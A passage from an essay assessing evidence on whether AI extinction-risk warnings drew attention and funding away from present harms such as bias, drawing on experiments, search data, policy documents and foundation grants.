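Their best example about politicians is from California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Legislators had evidently found time for both subjects, and if the distraction claim were right, one would expect Newsom to have favoured the bill he vetoed.

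Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the claim that the warnings drew attention from present harms was largely unsupported, but they acknowledged some trade-offs. For instance, removing prejudice from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which is a reason to check their reading of the evidence, especially where they count a lack of proof in the warnings' favour.

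### Three experiments on readers

The most direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, none of whom took part in more than one. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans.

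Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to one of four groups. Three of the groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the results.

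Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they rated how capable AI was of causing each. Hoes and Gilardi suspected that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third study used all three questions.

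As one would expect, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk, by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The distraction claim is about ratings for immediate harms, and the table shows how the existential headlines affected these.

| Question about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
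| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happened | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Without an adjustment, three or four would be expected to produce P values below 0.05 by chance even if all 69 were false.

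Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the first is statistically clear. The other is a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which just missed statistical significance. People in that study who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less if they occurred, which is the effect the critics feared. The fall did not recur in the third study, which deserves more weight because it was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one from each category. Its published figures imply that a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the three ten-point questions is unlikely. But all its participants were American, while half of those in the second study were British, so the headlines could have affected British readers differently.

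Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of both about equally, which is odd if they took "existential" literally, since existential harms include everyone's death.

The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its results section, where Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes was also more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that the discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

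### From readers to editors and legislators

A participant in these experiments could give bias and extinction a 10 each, but an editor with one front page or a foundation with a fixed budget can't give both top priority. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people in the first two studies to rank outcomes, which forces a choice, but they based their conclusion about distraction on the ratings. An editor could also believe that bias matters more than extinction and still put extinction on the front page because it sells.

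By the time of the experiments in February 2024, participants had lived through almost a year of public warnings, so the control group had probably already read many headlines about extinction. The experiments measure only the effect of reading five more, so comparing the four groups would not reveal any drop in concern about present harms that the warnings had already caused in all of them in 2023.

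The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also treats the Zurich results as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not in institutions. For the opposing view, it cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

The warnings may never have held much of the public's attention, whatever their effect on ministers. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public to demand better control of AI, concluded in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages centred on existential risk had not produced lasting mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death.

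Politicians have been harder to study. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and about 500 in May and June 2023, when the extinction statement came out. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%. Across the two surveys, 83% of officials expected AI to increase surveillance, 80% favoured stricter data privacy rules, and 52% favoured auditing hiring systems for bias. Support for regulation was therefore higher after the most intense months of the warnings, and the regulation officials wanted largely covered the critics' subjects. But the researchers did not ask about the warnings, and ChatGPT's release between the two surveys could explain the whole change.

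Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who criticised the pause letter in its first week, later gave up the distraction argument. When the Zurich paper appeared, he praised it and said that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the warnings had distracted neither individuals nor the groups that lobby for laws. He said that since President Biden's 2023 executive order, AI safety and AI ethics advocates had often benefited from each other's efforts, although they were generally unwilling to work together.

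### Searches, followers and grants

Much of the evidence that Swoboda and colleagues used came from Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and said he was closer to the people worried about existential risk than to their critics. In late 2023, he looked for signs of distraction outside the laboratory by examining new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers and grants. He also considered whether environmentalists had faced a similar problem.

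His search data began in January 2022 and covered 14 topics: four subjects, such as algorithmic bias and copyright; five critics, including Bender and Gebru; and five organisations, including the AI Now Institute. People searched for 11 of the 14 more after the warnings than in the months between ChatGPT's launch and the warnings. This alone shows little, for the reason given earlier about ChatGPT, so he also tried to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of interest in AI.

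He assumed that three things influence searches for a topic: interest in existential risk, interest in AI generally, and other causes. Interest in AI generally could also raise interest in existential risk. In simplified form, his model is:

searches for topic = a + b × (existential risk) + c × (AI in general) + other causes

He wanted to find b, which estimates how searches for a topic change when interest in existential risk rises and interest in AI stays the same.

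Grunewald measured the changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how much each topic's searches usually vary. When interest in existential risk rises by one standard deviation, his model predicts that searches for the Algorithmic Justice League will rise by 0.3 standard deviations (b = 0.3) and searches for copyright will fall by the same amount (b = −0.3). If searches for the League averaged 20 on some index, with a standard deviation of 10, they would rise to 23. These effects are modest, since a rise of 0.3 takes a topic from its median to about its 62nd percentile. The two do not cancel out, because far more people search for copyright, mostly for reasons unconnected with AI. He considered the copyright figure fairly uninformative for that reason.

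For ten of the 14 topics, the 95% interval around the estimate included zero, so he couldn't tell whether interest in existential risk had raised searches, lowered them or had no effect. Among the other four, searches rose for Bender (0.4) and the League, and fell for AI ethics (−0.1) and copyright.

Both clear increases are for a critic or a critics' organisation, and both clear decreases are for subjects. This would happen if the warnings made the critics better known as opponents without making people curious about the harms the critics studied, but the estimate for algorithmic bias doesn't fit that explanation. It was 0.2 (interval −0.03 to 0.39), so if anything people looked up bias more when they were also looking up extinction.

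Grunewald called this evidence weak because the model assumes that the "other causes" of each kind of search are unrelated. A Senate hearing on AI could lead people to search for both extinction and bias, and the model might then show one search as causing the other. The model also assumes no influence in the opposite direction, although an article about Bender's objections could easily lead a reader to look up existential risk. As a check, he ran the model on five well-known safety researchers and writers, who should all have gained from interest in existential risk. Four did, but the estimate for the fifth, Paul Christiano, was −0.1. An error of that size in an easy case is a good reason to ignore the equally small fall for AI ethics.

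In his Twitter figures, critics gained followers at least as fast during and after the spring of 2023 as before. Whittaker, Narayanan and Bender each had a sudden jump in followers around that time. These jumps count against the idea that the warnings drew attention away from the critics, but the new followers may have been interested in the dispute and not in data workers.

The grants are better evidence, because a foundation can't give the same money to two groups. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, an increase from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. Ford's support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from about $114,000 a year under a 2021 grant to about $443,000 a year under an August 2023 grant. Grunewald noted that foundations can take months to approve a grant and longer to change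 their priorities, so the figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding but not a slow decline.

The comparison with environmentalism was inconclusive. People rarely complain that climate change distracts from overfishing or the loss of birds, and safety advocates sometimes cite this as proof that attention to one problem need not reduce attention to another. Grunewald thought such complaints might instead be rare because hardly any environmentalists care only about the near term. He also thought there might be a case for complaining that air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, gets too little attention beside climate change.

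### Biden's order and its revocation

Grunewald's main evidence on policy was the executive order on AI that Biden signed on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit. According to Brookings, Biden required developers of certain AI systems to share safety test results with the government, and told the federal standards agency to set rules for red-team testing, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. He also ordered guidance for landlords, benefits programmes and federal contractors to keep algorithms from worsening discrimination, and asked Congress for a privacy law. Other parts of the order covered fraud and lost jobs. Buolamwini, who warned that same month about legislative attention being diverted, called the order quite comprehensive.

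Officials would not have written this order if fear of extinction had left them no room for other concerns. Grunewald counted the summit's agenda as some evidence for the critics, but he gave it less weight than the order because an international meeting has a reason to concentrate on dangers that cross borders. The critics' case is stronger in Britain because the government set up a new institute for frontier AI while its standard on public bodies' algorithms remained voluntary and little used. But the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, an article on AI and the global South.

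President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This removed the legal basis for both the requirement to share safety tests and the work on discrimination. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) write that his administration presented such policies as barriers to innovation and later proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, which Congress rejected. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* describes a shift in focus from safety to security. Some safety advocates now make the reverse of the critics' complaint, saying that the association with bias has made "safety" a suspect word in Washington and their own warnings harder to deliver.

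With the revocation, an administration that wanted faster development removed protections against both present harms and extinction. That is hard to reconcile with the view that the two concerns simply compete.

### What officials wrote about

Two studies from 2026 track which AI risks official American documents mention. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues examined 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never passed. They used a language model to record which of 24 risks each document mentioned and whether it described measures against them in detail. Migineishvili and colleagues read the reports of 18 state committees on AI, nearly all from 2023 or later, and classified the risks in the same way.

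| Risk | Federal documents mentioning it | State reports mentioning it |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 (48.5%) | 16% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 (26.9%) | 44% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 (18.0%) | 11% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 (12.7%) | 61% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 (5.6%) | 0% |
| Environmental harm | 38 (5.6%) | 16% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 (5.3%) | 44% |

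Federal documents mentioned discrimination more than twice as often as AI pursuing its own goals, the risk closest to the loss of control that Bengio and Tegmark warned about. They were also more likely to discuss discrimination in detail (43% of mentions, against 26%). No state report raised AI pursuing its own goals. However, more federal documents mentioned dangerous capabilities than discrimination, so a critic could reasonably say that severe risks as a group got more federal attention than bias.

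The federal count covers six years but doesn't compare the periods before and after the warnings, so it can't show whether the warnings changed anything. Hung and colleagues also excluded most general laws. Federal anti-discrimination law applies to a biased hiring program whether or not the statute mentions AI, but no comparable older law covers a system that escapes its makers' control. A low count for discrimination may therefore mean that officials thought existing law already covered it.

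National security was a much bigger subject in Congress than extinction. ETO's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* covers 147 AI-related laws enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, most of which came from the annual defence acts and concerned national security. National security is therefore probably the first place to look for what crowded out bias in Congress.

The state reports also bear on the distraction claim. Migineishvili and colleagues complain that the state committees overlooked low-paid data workers in the global South and said little about AI's energy use, two subjects that critics accused the pause letter of leaving out. The committees didn't discuss rogue AI at all, so something else must explain these omissions. The most likely explanations are enthusiasm for AI and the choice of advisers. The committees discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks,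 and of the 35 outsiders who informed New Jersey's report, 19 came from industry and three from civic groups.

### Money since 2023

Groups working on present harms still attract large donors. In October 2025 the MacArthur Foundation and nine other foundations, including Ford, Mozilla and Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, which commits $500 million over five years to giving people a say in the future of AI. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) describes the shared fund's first awards in May 2026, when $8 million went to an initial set of organisations and $10 million was set aside for an open call.

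Some of the grant money went to critics of the warnings. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 for the AI Now Institute, and Causeartist, a website about social enterprise, names DAIR among the nine groups that received that amount. Data & Society is helping to lead a $3 million programme on AI and civic life.

The headline figure overstates what these groups have gained. The $18 million is less than 4% of the commitment, and the ten foundations also support the arts, education and other work that has little to do with biased algorithms or data workers. Still, the pattern among these donors is the opposite of what we would expect if the distraction claim were true.

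One reason may be that the two sides mostly draw on different donors. Open Philanthropy, the Center for AI Safety's main backer, also funded work on pandemics, global health and farm animals. If it had never taken an interest in AI, its money would more likely have gone to those causes than to DAIR. In that case the warnings could have taken money from other causes but not from the critics, as with the imaginary committee that dropped its hearings on broadband.

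Distraction is more likely in government research funding, because researchers on both sides apply to the same agencies. The applications rejected before and after the spring of 2023, with the reviewers' reasons, would show whether good proposals on bias or surveillance had begun to lose to proposals on catastrophic risk. Lists of awards would be poor evidence because they include only the winning projects.
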